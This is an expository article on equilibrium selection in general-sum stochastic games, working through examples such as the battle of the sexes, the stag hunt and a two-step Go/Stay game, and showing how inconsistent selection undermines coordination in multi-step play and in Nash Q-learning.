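# Equilibrium selection in general-sum stochastic games, and how inconsistent selection breaks multi-step coordination

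## Stochastic games and why they can have many equilibria

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a mathematical model of several players who act over many steps and whose actions change the situation they face. At each step every player picks an action, and the current state and all the actions together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. Solan and Vieille (2015) note in *Stochastic games* that it was the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, list pricing, fisheries and game-playing programs among its later applications.

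Many of these applications are general-sum games, in which the players' rewards need not be opposed or identical. For example, two shops compete for the same customers, yet both lose from a price war. Such games usually have several Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which one the players use. This problem arises once in a one-step game but can arise at every step of a stochastic game, where the selections at different steps have to be compatible.

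### A game with one step

In the battle of the sexes game, two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football. Player 1 picks the row, and the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. Here each player's best response is to go wherever the other goes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that are all best responses to one another. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, which involve no randomising. In one, both players go to the opera, with payoffs (2, 1), and in the other, both go to the football, with payoffs (1, 2).

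There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise, each between actions that give it the same expected payoff. If player 1 goes to the opera with probability p, player 2 expects p from Opera and 2(1 − p) from Football, and these are equal at p = 2/3. By the same reasoning, player 2 goes to the opera with probability 1/3. The two then choose different events with probability 5/9, and each expects a payoff of only 2/3, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through this game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and concludes that, in machine learning, "converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance, since a player's equilibrium payoff in this game can be as high as 2 or as low as 0.67.

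### Policies, values and stage games

A stochastic game has $n$ players and a finite set of states. In state $s$, each player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$. The joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ gives player $i$ the reward $r_i(s,a)$ and moves the game to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Play either stops after a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$, or continues forever. If it continues forever, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total finite.

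A policy $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s rule for choosing action probabilities. It may in general depend on everything that has happened so far. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, separates out two simpler kinds: a Markovian policy depends only on the state and the time, and a stationary policy on the state alone. Given everyone's policies $\pi$, player $i$'s value is the total reward it expects from state $s$ onward:

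$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Its Q-value is what it expects if the players first take a particular joint action and only then follow their policies:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^{\pi}(s').$$

The sum on the right is the continuation value, the player's expected earnings from the next step on.

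At a fixed state $s$, the Q-values give every player a payoff for every joint action, which defines a one-step game called the stage game at $s$. Its payoffs can be very different from the rewards. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, every reward is zero and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If both players choose their first action, the game moves to a state worth (10, 0), and otherwise to a state worth (0, 10). The stage game therefore pays (9, 0) in one cell and (0, 9) in the other three, a sharp conflict that comes entirely from the values of the next states.

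### The one-step deviation argument

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that depend only on the state (and on the time, if the horizon is finite) and that form a Nash equilibrium from every state, including states that play never reaches. Maskin and Tirole introduced the concept in 1988, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020). If unreached states were excluded, an equilibrium could rest on a threat to do something ruinous in one of them, because the player would never have to carry it out. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) also notes that a Nash equilibrium of the game written out as one big table of complete strategies is in general not Markov perfect.

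By the one-step deviation argument, policies form a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when, at every state, they form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game whose payoffs are the Q-values of those same policies. This means we don't have to separately check whether a player could gain by deviating at several states or forever.

One direction is immediate, since a profitable change of a single action is already a profitable deviation. For the other, suppose no single change pays at any state, and consider a plan that deviates over k steps. Returning to the prescribed action at the last of these steps cannot lower the payoff, so a plan that deviates over k − 1 steps does at least as well. Repeating the argument removes every deviation without lowering the payoff, so no finite plan is profitable. Discounting extends this to plans that deviate forever. Payoffs after a distant enough step are worth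 almost nothing, so an endless plan that gained a fixed amount would still gain if it were cut off at that step, and finite plans never gain. Deng and colleagues prove the discounted case more compactly. They fix the other players' policies and study the map that takes a guess at one player's value in each state and returns the most that player could earn by choosing one action and then receiving the guessed value of the next state. This map multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so it has a single fixed point, the player's optimal value. If no one-step change pays, the player's current value is that fixed point and is therefore optimal.

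Most of the difficulty arises from the condition that the Q-values come from the same policies. Suppose player 1 can stop and collect 1.5, or go on to play the battle of the sexes with player 2. Going on is better if both players will then choose the opera, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2, and worse if both will choose football, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. There are therefore two Markov perfect equilibria in which player 1 either goes on and both choose the opera, or stops because both would choose football. Going on and then choosing football is not an equilibrium, although going on is part of the first equilibrium and football is part of the second.

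### Backward induction

With a finite horizon the argument turns into a method. After the last step every continuation value is zero, so the stage games at the last step consist of the rewards alone. Farina's notes describe the rest as a loop that runs from the end of the game to the beginning:

1. At time $t$ and state $s$, build the stage game with payoffs $r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{i,t+1}(s')$.
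2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of it, and let the players' policies at $s$ and $t$ be that equilibrium.
3. Set $V_{i,t}(s)$ to what player $i$ expects to earn in it, and move one step back.

The result is a Markov perfect equilibrium, because each stage game takes its continuation values from the equilibria already fixed for later steps. But the second instruction doesn't specify which Nash equilibrium to choose. If two players play the battle of the sexes twice without discounting, the second round has three equilibria. Whichever one they will use adds a constant to each player's payoff in every cell of the first round, so the first round has the same three equilibria, and the whole game has nine Markov perfect equilibria. These include (4, 2) and (2, 4), an even (3, 3) if the players take turns, and 4/3 each if they randomise both times. In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement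 Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) regard having many equilibria as typical of stochastic games, and observe that most work on learning algorithms aims at reaching some equilibrium rather than a good one.

Backward induction starts from the last step, so it can't be applied to a game without one. Such games still have stationary equilibria. Shapley proved this for two players with exactly opposed rewards, and in 1964 Fink and Takahashi each extended the result to any finite number of players with arbitrary rewards. Deng and colleagues showed that approximating a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-step game. In that sense, the extra steps add no new kind of difficulty to finding an equilibrium, though choosing among several is a separate problem.

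### Where selection does not matter

With a single player, the stage game is a list of numbers, one for each action, and solving it means picking the largest. Since tied actions have the same value, the choice among them doesn't affect earlier steps.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, behave almost as well. Write $u(x,y)$ for player 1's payoff when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$, and suppose that $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria. Then

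$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y').$$

The first inequality holds because $x$ is a best response to $y$, and the second because $y'$ is a best response to $x'$ and player 2 wants $u$ to be small. Swapping the two equilibria gives $u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y)$, so all four payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value. The strategies are also interchangeable. Since $u(x',y) = u(x,y)$, $x'$ is a best response to $y$, and since $u(x',y) = u(x',y')$, $y$ is a best response to $x'$, so $(x',y)$ is also an equilibrium.

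Shapley's algorithm, described in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), relies on this uniqueness. It starts from any guess at the values, replaces each state's value with the value of its stage game, and repeats, without needing to know which equilibrium the players will use. For example, suppose two states alternate whatever the players do, $\gamma$ = 0.9, and the one-step game has value 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The values must satisfy V(first) = 0.9 V(second) and V(second) = 1 + 0.9 V(first), which gives V(first) ≈ 4.74 and V(second) ≈ 5.26.

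Both properties fail in the battle of the sexes. Player 1's payoff is 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium, and if player 1 plays the opera equilibrium while player 2 plays the football equilibrium, both get 0. The second property can also fail on its own. Garrido-Merchán describes two players who each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols agree. If two training runs settle on different symbols, each run scores 1, but a player from the first run paired with a player from the second scores 0.

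General-sum algorithms therefore need a rule for selecting one equilibrium when a stage game has several. Nash Q-learning replaces the zero-sum value in Shapley's algorithm with the value of a Nash equilibrium, and it works only if all players use the same selection rule. Zinkevich and colleagues proved in 2005 that in some games, even with a shared rule, no method can recover the stationary equilibrium from the Q-values alone.

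### Correlated equilibrium

Players who can see a shared signal have more options. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions. The signal draws a joint action from $\sigma$ and tells each player only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Formally, for every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that the signal may recommend and every alternative $b_i$,

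$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. In a stochastic game the payoffs $u_i$ are the Q-values at the state. In the battle of the sexes, a coin flip that sends both players to the opera or both to the football gives each of them 1.5, and they never miss each other.

The signal can also give a higher total payoff than any mixture of Nash equilibria. In the game of chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and nothing if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The two pure Nash equilibria give a total of 9, and the mixed one gives 9.33. Garrido-Merchán considers a signal that tells both drivers to swerve half the time, and tells only one to swerve the other half, choosing each driver equally often. A driver told to go straight knows that the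 other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, and expects 14/3 from either action, so has no reason to disobey. The total is 10.5, the most any correlated equilibrium of the game achieves.

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in $\sigma$, so linear programming can find one, which is much easier than finding a Nash equilibrium. Players still have to select an equilibrium, and they have more candidates because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. They also need access to the same signal while they play.

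### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria. The two criteria conflict in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium and some player more, so (Stag, Stag) is payoff dominant. Risk dominance compares the product of the players' losses from deviating alone. A hunter loses 4 − 3 = 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 − 1 = 2 by leaving the hare equilibrium. Since 2 × 2 is greater than 1 × 1, (Hare, Hare) is risk dominant. Equivalently, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2.5 from the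 stag and 3 from the hare. The stag has the higher expected payoff only if the hunter thinks the other will choose it with probability above two-thirds. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and favoured risk dominance.

In a stochastic game, the risk-dominant equilibrium at one state can depend on which equilibrium the players select at another. Suppose a joint stag hunt also leads to a state where the continuation value for both hunters is 3 higher than after any other outcome (again without discounting). Hunting the stag together is now worth 7 to each hunter, and a hunter who deviates alone loses 4, so the stag equilibrium becomes risk dominant as well as payoff dominant. If the players would select a poorer equilibrium in that later state, the bonus could vanish, and the hare equilibrium would be risk dominant again.

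### Three ways to be inconsistent

Selection can be inconsistent between players, between steps or states, and between learning updates.

A mismatch occurs when players carry out their parts of different equilibria, which can happen even if each follows a sensible rule. If one stag hunter applies payoff dominance and the other risk dominance, the first hunts the stag alone and gets 1, less than it would get in any equilibrium.

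Even if players always select the same equilibrium as each other, they can lose when that selection changes between steps or states, so that the same stage payoffs lead to different equilibria at different points. The change does no harm if everyone foresees it. For example, taking turns in the twice-played battle of the sexes is an equilibrium, and the fairest of the pure ones. The change does harm when a player based an earlier decision on a continuation value that the later selection does not yield. Player 1 loses in this way by giving up 1.5 in the expectation that both players will go to the opera, when both then go to the football.

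A learning algorithm solves the same stage game many times, with slightly revised Q-values at each update or episode, and the equilibrium it selects can also change from one solution to the next. Suppose the algorithm always picks the welfare-maximising equilibrium, the one with the largest sum of payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, the two pure equilibria tie at 3. If player 2's estimated payoff at the football is 2.01, the algorithm picks the football, and if it is 1.99, the opera. An estimation error of a hundredth in one player's payoff can therefore move the other player's value between 1 and 2, whereas in a zero-sum game the same error could move the value by at most a hundredth. Here player 1's best first move, to stop or to go on, would flip every time the estimate crossed 2.

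## A two-step game solved by hand

In the earlier example, only one player chose whether to stop or go on to the battle of the sexes. If both players make this choice, each needs the other to go on too, so whether they get there depends on what they expect to happen later. A two-step game is enough to show this and small enough to solve completely.

At step 1 both players choose Go or Stay at the same time. A player who stays collects $c$, and the game then ends for both. A player who goes alone gets 0. If both go, they play the following game at step 2, with no discounting:

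| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

This is a battle of the sexes with a wider gap between the payoffs. Its pure equilibria are (A,A) and (B,B). In the mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays A with probability 3/4 and player 2 plays A with probability 1/4. Each player's mix gives the other an expected payoff of 0.75 from either action, and they match with probability 3/8.

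### Nine equilibria when staying pays 0.5

Let $(v_1, v_2)$ be the payoffs of whichever equilibrium the players will use at step 2. These are the continuation values at step 1, where the stage game is therefore:

| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $v_1$, $v_2$ | 0, $c$ |
| Stay | $c$, 0 | $c$, $c$ |

With $c$ = 0.5, both continuation values are above $c$ under all three selections. Each player then wants to do what the other does, as in the stag hunt, so step 1 has three equilibria: both go, both stay, or both randomise. When both randomise, player 1 goes with probability $c/v_2$, because player 2 is then indifferent between going, with an expected payoff of that probability times $v_2$, and staying, with a payoff of $c$. Likewise, player 2 goes with probability $c/v_1$. If the players will choose (A,A) in step 2, player 1 goes with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/6. These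 probabilities swap if they will choose (B,B), and both are 2/3 if they will play the mixed equilibrium in step 2.

Three equilibria at step 2, with three at step 1 for each of them, make nine subgame-perfect equilibria. Subgame perfection makes the same demand as Markov perfection but lets strategies depend on the past. In this game the two coincide, because step 2 has only one possible past. The nine pay as follows:

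| Equilibrium at step 2 | Both go | Both stay | Both randomise at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 3, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (B,B) | 1, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mixed | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Six of the nine are worth no more than staying at home. A fixed selection rule at step 1 doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because the equilibrium it selects depends on step 2. Risk dominance, for example, selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. If (A,A) will follow, the players would lose 2.5 and 0.5 by deviating from the Go equilibrium, and 0.5 each by deviating from the Stay equilibrium. The products are 1.25 and 0.25, so both players go. If the mixed equilibrium will follow, the products are 0.0625 for Go and 0.25 for Stay, so both stay at home.

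### One player expects (A,A), the other (B,B)

Suppose player 1 follows the equilibrium "both go, then (A,A)" and player 2 follows the equilibrium "both go, then (B,B)". Both go, then player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, so each gets 0. Either could have gotten 0.5 by staying, and every equilibrium in the table gives each player more than 0.

The players lose everything because their beliefs about step 2 are incompatible. Nothing they observe before step 2 can correct those beliefs, because both equilibria prescribe the same actions at step 1. Going was not a mistake, given what each player knew. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to go and then play A with probability $q$. Player 1 can expect to earn $3q$ from A or $1-q$ from B, and the larger of these is at least 0.75, its value at $q = 1/4$. So as long as the other player goes, going is better than staying for 0.5, whatever a player believes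 about step 2.

The players would do better if each tossed their own fair coin to choose between A and B, since each would then expect 1. But this is not an equilibrium, because player 1 expects 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. Player 2 has the same reason to prefer B. If both switch to the action they prefer, they are back at (A,B).

### When staying pays 1.5

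When $c$ rises to 1.5, most of the game's equilibria disappear. If (A,A) will follow, player 2 gets at most 1 by going, so it stays whatever player 1 does. Player 1 would get 3 if both went, but going alone pays 0, so it stays too. If (B,B) will follow, the same happens with the players swapped. If the mixed equilibrium will follow, going pays each player at most 0.75, so both stay. Both players therefore stay and get 1.5 under every Nash selection at step 2.

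The problem is how the equilibria divide the payoffs, since (A,A) and (B,B) both total 4, more than the total of 3 from staying. The players can even out the division by using a shared fair coin. If both see the coin at step 2 and play A on heads and B on tails, they reach a correlated equilibrium of that step with expected payoffs (2, 2). Each player then does better by going than by staying if the other goes, so "both go" becomes an equilibrium. "Both stay" is still an equilibrium, so the coin makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

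The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it selects (A,A) with probability $w$, the players expect $1+2w$ and $3-2w$, which both exceed 1.5 when $w$ is between 1/4 and 3/4. The timing of the flip matters more, because if the players see the result before step 1, whichever of them is due to get 1 will stay and end the game. A welfare-maximising rule at step 2 doesn't settle the choice, because (A,A), (B,B) and the coin all give a total payoff of 4. Whether the players reach step 2 therefore depends on how the rule breaks the tie.

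### Many steps in a row

The payoff lost to mismatches depends on the number of steps and on how a player's choices at different steps are related. To set aside the conflict over who gets 3, suppose that the players now choose A or B at each of $T$ steps, and that a match on either option gives each player 1. Neither option is favoured, so each player picks at random.

If both players pick again at every step, they match at each step with probability 1/2 and at all $T$ steps with probability $2^{-T}$, which is 1/1024 for ten steps. If each player instead picks once and keeps that choice for the whole episode, they match at every step with probability 1/2. The expected number of mismatches is $T/2$ either way, but picking again at every step causes at least one mismatch in nearly every episode, whereas keeping one pick causes $T$ mismatches in half the episodes and none in the rest. Keeping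 one pick is therefore much better if a single mismatch ruins the whole episode, as when two people carry a table through ten narrow doorways, and no better on average if each step counts separately.

Players who see the result of each step can cut the expected number of mismatches, though their chance of matching throughout is still 1/2. They pick at random until they match, and then repeat the choice that matched. A mismatch occurs at step $t$ only if the players have missed at every step up to and including $t$, which has probability $2^{-t}$. The expected number of mismatches is therefore

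$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 2^{-t} = 1 - 2^{-T},$$

which stays below 1 however long the game lasts. For ten steps the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance that all ten steps match | Expected mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random pick at every step | 1/1024 | 5 |
| One random pick, kept throughout | 1/2 | 5 |
| Random until the first match, then repeat | 1/2 | 1023/1024 |

A policy that depends only on the state and the time can't carry out the last of these rules, because the rule treats a pair that has already matched differently from a pair that has not. With nine steps left, a pair that has matched can expect 9 each, and a pair that has not can expect about 8. If someone then offers each player 8.5 to leave, the pair that has matched should refuse and the other should accept, even though the game is in the same state. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*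 (Boutilier, 1999) adds the state of the players' coordination mechanism to the state of the game before computing values. The players can then decide whether a coordination problem is worth taking on, which is the choice between Go and Stay.

### Precedent in repeated coordination games

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) is the standard treatment of how past success can guide later choices. It characterises the best strategies for certain repeated coordination games in which the players have identical preferences but can't be sure how their partners will respond to having several equilibria. The players use precedents as focal points, which are options that stand out enough for each player to expect the other to choose them. Such play can be both optimal and a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In some examples, the players even choose dominated actions early on, which have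 a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the other player does, in the hope of producing a useful precedent.

*Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) reports that the recommended rule for two options is to choose each with probability 1/2 until the players match, then either repeat that choice or alternate in a fixed order. For three options, the players start with equal probabilities. If they fail to match, they rule out the two options they chose and both take the remaining one.

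Three options are therefore easier than two. *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2020) gives the best possible results for every number of options, counting the rounds until the first match. With three options, the players are certain to match within two rounds, and they need 5/3 rounds on average. With two options, they need 2 rounds on average, the one expected mismatch calculated above plus the round in which they match, and no rule guarantees a match in any fixed number of rounds. After a miss on two options, the players' situations are mirror images of each other, so they miss again if both switch or both stay, and they can match only by choosing at random.

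Adding many more options does little further harm. After a first miss, both players can choose at random between the two options they just tried, which gives them a 1/2 chance of matching in each later round. With $m$ options, the expected time is therefore $1 + 2(1 - 1/m) = 3 - 2/m$ rounds. For 100 options that is 2.98 rounds, compared with 100 if the players kept choosing at random from all the options.

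### What the result assumes about labels

All of this assumes that the players have no common names for their options, which is why they open at random. If they had such names, Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out, a rule could specify a winning pair of choices, and the players would match in the first round.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, explain why players without shared names for their options have to randomise. Each player around a table chooses one of four identical objects, and all of them win $12 if they choose the same one. If a player asks a game theory consultant for advice, "take A" is useless, because another player's consultant may well give the name A to a different object. The only sound recommendation is to choose each object with probability 1/4. If one of the four objects looks different, everyone can pick it out, and two players can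 match at once.

A difference in payoffs can let players identify the same option, as a label would, even when it makes that option worse. Suppose there are two players, and a match on the fourth object pays $x$ instead of $12. Choosing at random among the other three gives a match one time in three, worth $4 on average, so both players should take the fourth object whenever $x$ is above 4.

But being able to tell options apart is not always enough. If two of the four objects are of one kind and two of another, and the players have no shared view of which kind comes first, the chance of a match falls back to 1/4. The players also need what Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm, a commonly known way of ranking the candidates. The players of the two-step game agree on which action is A and which is B, but they still get 0 because they have no meta-norm that ranks (A,A) against (B,B).

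### What the result assumes about observation

Goyal and Janssen's other conditions are that the players observe and remember every action and payoff, and can communicate only by playing. Each also knows that the other is rational, and that the other knows this in turn.

With two options, each player needs to see only their own payoff, because a payoff of 0 means the partner chose the other option. With three, a payoff of 0 means the partner could have chosen either of the other two, so the rule of dropping both first choices works only if the players see each other's actions.

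If success also depends on luck, a failure no longer proves a mismatch. Ballard and Boosey, in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, model two players looking for compatible platforms when outcomes are noisy and switching is costly. The model predicts that the players do not switch while their shared belief that their platforms are compatible is strong enough. Below that threshold they randomise, and they switch more often when they are more pessimistic, when switching costs are lower, and when compatible platforms succeed more reliably, because a failure is then stronger evidence of a mismatch.

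Learning programs can also settle on a precedent without a rule for it. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, describe fictitious play, in which each agent counts how often its partner has chosen each action and plays its best response to those frequencies. Once the agents match, each further match makes them expect the same actions again, so they stay matched. In their simulations of a game with two equally good matches, agents that learned only from their own rewards coordinated quickly, and each match emerged in about half of the trials. Agents paired from different trials would therefore mismatch about half the time, like the earlier players who had settled on different symbols.

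### Repeating or alternating

Goyal and Janssen's main objection is that the rule for two options lets players either repeat the choice that matched or alternate. Either pattern is optimal if both players follow it. If one repeats and the other alternates, they miss in the next round, and neither can tell from any finite record of past matches which pattern the other has in mind. In their view, rational players can develop a convention only if they already share another, at least about how to continue after a success. Fictitious play avoids this problem only by assuming that the partner's choices follow a fixed pattern, which a player that is itself learning has reason to doubt.

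Bhaskar's *Breaking the Symmetry* (1997) quantifies the objection. Two players choose between two options in each of two rounds, and each earns 1 whenever their choices match. They randomise in the first round, and again in the second if they missed. After a match, each player follows one of two conventions, repeating the choice or switching. If both follow the same convention, they match with probability 1/2 in the first round and 3/4 in the second, so each gets 1.25 in total. (Bhaskar's payoff table has 1.5 here, but the probabilities add up to 1.25.) If one repeats and the other switches, the second-round probability falls to 1/4 and each gets 0.75. Choosing between the conventions is itself a coordination problem with two equally good answers. If each player chooses by an independent coin toss, each gets 1 on average, the same as if they ignored the first round and randomised again.

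The difficulty disappears with three options. A first-round match leaves two unused options with nothing to distinguish them, so repeating the matched option is the only choice both players can be sure of. With two options, a match singles out the unused option as clearly as the used one. The problem doesn't arise in Kuusisto and Rönnholm's games because play ends at the first match.

### Conflict of interest

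The precedent result covers players with identical preferences, but the players in step 2 of the Go/Stay game have conflicting ones. Bhaskar's analysis applies to this case, and the conflict makes the choice of convention easier. Suppose they play step 2 twice, randomising between insisting on their own favourite and giving way. If the convention is to repeat whatever matched first, the player whose favourite is matched first gets 6 over the two rounds and the other gets 2. Each player then insists with probability 21/26, about 0.81, so they match in the first round only 31% of the time and each expects 1.76 over both rounds. If the convention is to swap after a match, both players get 4 whichever favourite is matched first. Neither has a reason to insist, so they match in the first round half the time and each expects 2.375. If they ignored the first round's outcome when playing the second,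 each would expect 1.5.

The conflict breaks the tie between the conventions, so players who look for the best symmetric rule will find only one. The choice of convention also affects whether they start. If the reward for staying were 2 and the two rounds followed a joint Go, players who would swap would have a reason to go, while players who would repeat would stay at home. The uniqueness of the best rule depends on the number of rounds. Bhaskar finds that patient players in an endless game have many ways of removing the conflict entirely, which reopens the choice among conventions. For patient players in such repeated games, Palfrey and Rogers (2014), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, propose that some strategies stand out because they are simple and efficient, and report experiments that support many aspects of the theory.

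A long shared history doesn't help players who have already committed to different equilibria. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on a game that gave payoffs of (4, 1) for one match, (2, 2) for the other and (0, 0) for a miss, repeated for 100 steps. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximised some measure of joint welfare, and a punishment policy that it used whenever its partner departed from the cooperative one. Two agents that maximised the sum of payoffs averaged 3.97 and 1.01 per step, and two that also penalised inequality averaged 2.00 each. When one kind was paired with the other, both agents averaged 0.00.

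These agents could react to everything their partners did, but each had a standard of cooperation that the other's play violated. Stastny and colleagues doubt that making agents more flexible would solve the problem. An agent loses nothing by settling on the first match when interests coincide, but when they conflict, an agent that will accept any efficient outcome gives its partner a reason to hold out for the one the partner prefers.

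## Nash Q-learning and Correlated-Q learning on grid worlds

The agents in that experiment learned one repeated game, and each held to its own standard of cooperation. Nash Q-learning agents learn a stochastic game whose rewards and transitions they don't know at the start, and each computes an equilibrium of a stage game every time it updates its estimates. Hu and Wellman (1998) proposed the method in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* and gave a proof that it converges to a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. They recommended it for games with a unique equilibrium, and advised combining it with other learning techniques when there are several.

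### The Nash-Q update

Ordinary Q-learning, for a single agent, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. When action $a$ yields reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In a game, the best next action depends on what the others will do. Nash-Q assumes that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at $s'$. Each learner keeps a table of estimates for every player, including itself, and repeats these steps:

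1. Act in state $s$, and observe all the actions $a$, all the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Take the estimates $Q_1(s',\cdot), \dots, Q_n(s',\cdot)$ as the payoffs of a one-step game.
3. Compute a Nash equilibrium of that game, selecting one if there are several.
4. Let $V_j(s')$ be player $j$'s expected payoff in the selected equilibrium, and update every player's table, with learning rate $\alpha$:

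$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r_j + \gamma V_j(s')\big].$$

A learner has to see the other players' rewards as well as their actions, because it can't compute an equilibrium without everyone's payoffs. Each learner also stores a large table, with 32 numbers per state when two players have four actions each.

The formula makes $V_j(s')$ look like a definite number, so the selection is easy to overlook. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a stage game generally has many equilibria, so the update is nondeterministic without a selection rule. If all the learners start with the same tables, see the same events and share a rule, their tables remain identical. If their rules differ, their tables can diverge even when they see the same events. Further experience does not correct this, because $V_j(s')$ is the payoff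 of the equilibrium the learner selected, regardless of what the players actually do at $s'$.

### How a tiny error changes the selected equilibrium

Single-agent Q-learning converges because its update shrinks errors, like the map in the one-step deviation argument. If two Q-tables differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every entry, their largest entries at any state also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. A backup carries the next state's value, discounted by $\gamma$, back to the current state, so after one backup the tables differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. A map with this property is a contraction, and repeating it brings every starting table to the same limit.

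Selecting an equilibrium can instead amplify an error. In step 2 of the Go/Stay game, (A,A) gives payoffs (3,1) and (B,B) gives (1,3). Both total 4, so under the welfare-maximising rule a slight error decides which is selected, as in the battle of the sexes. If the learners' estimate of player 2's payoff from (B,B) moves from 2.99 to 3.01, player 1's backed-up value drops from 3 to 1, a change 100 times as large. With estimates ten times as accurate, a move from 2.999 to 3.001 would cause the same drop, 1,000 times as large as the move. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, player 1's target for going on jumps between 2.7 and 0.9. More data doesn't necessarily end the jumps, because if the rewards are noisy, the two estimated totals keep crossing as they approach 4.

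A different selection rule moves the jump but can't remove it. Suppose each player also receives a bonus $b$, which may be negative, whenever it plays A. If $b$ is above 1, the only equilibrium is (A,A), which pays player 1 more than 4. If $b$ is below −1, the only equilibrium is (B,B), which pays player 1 exactly 1. For $b$ between −1 and 1, (A,A) pays player 1 at least 2, and the other two equilibria pay at most 1. As $b$ rises from below −1 to above 1, any rule that picks a Nash equilibrium must therefore make player 1's value jump by at least 1 at some point.

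### Conditions that make selection harmless

Hu and Wellman's proof avoids the jump by restricting the stage games. It relies on two special kinds of equilibrium:

- A global optimum gives every player the highest payoff it can get from any joint action.
- A saddle point is an equilibrium in which no player loses if the others depart from it.

In the stag hunt, the stag equilibrium is a global optimum because neither hunter can get more than 4. The hare equilibrium is a saddle point because a hunter who goes for the hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Neither the battle of the sexes nor chicken has an equilibrium that is a global optimum or a saddle point.

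The payoff at a global optimum is just the largest number in a player's table, so it changes by no more than the table does, as in ordinary Q-learning. For saddle points, let $u$ and $u'$ be two versions of player 1's payoffs that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with saddle points $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$. Then

$$u(x,y) \le u(x,y') \le u'(x,y') + \varepsilon \le u'(x',y') + \varepsilon.$$

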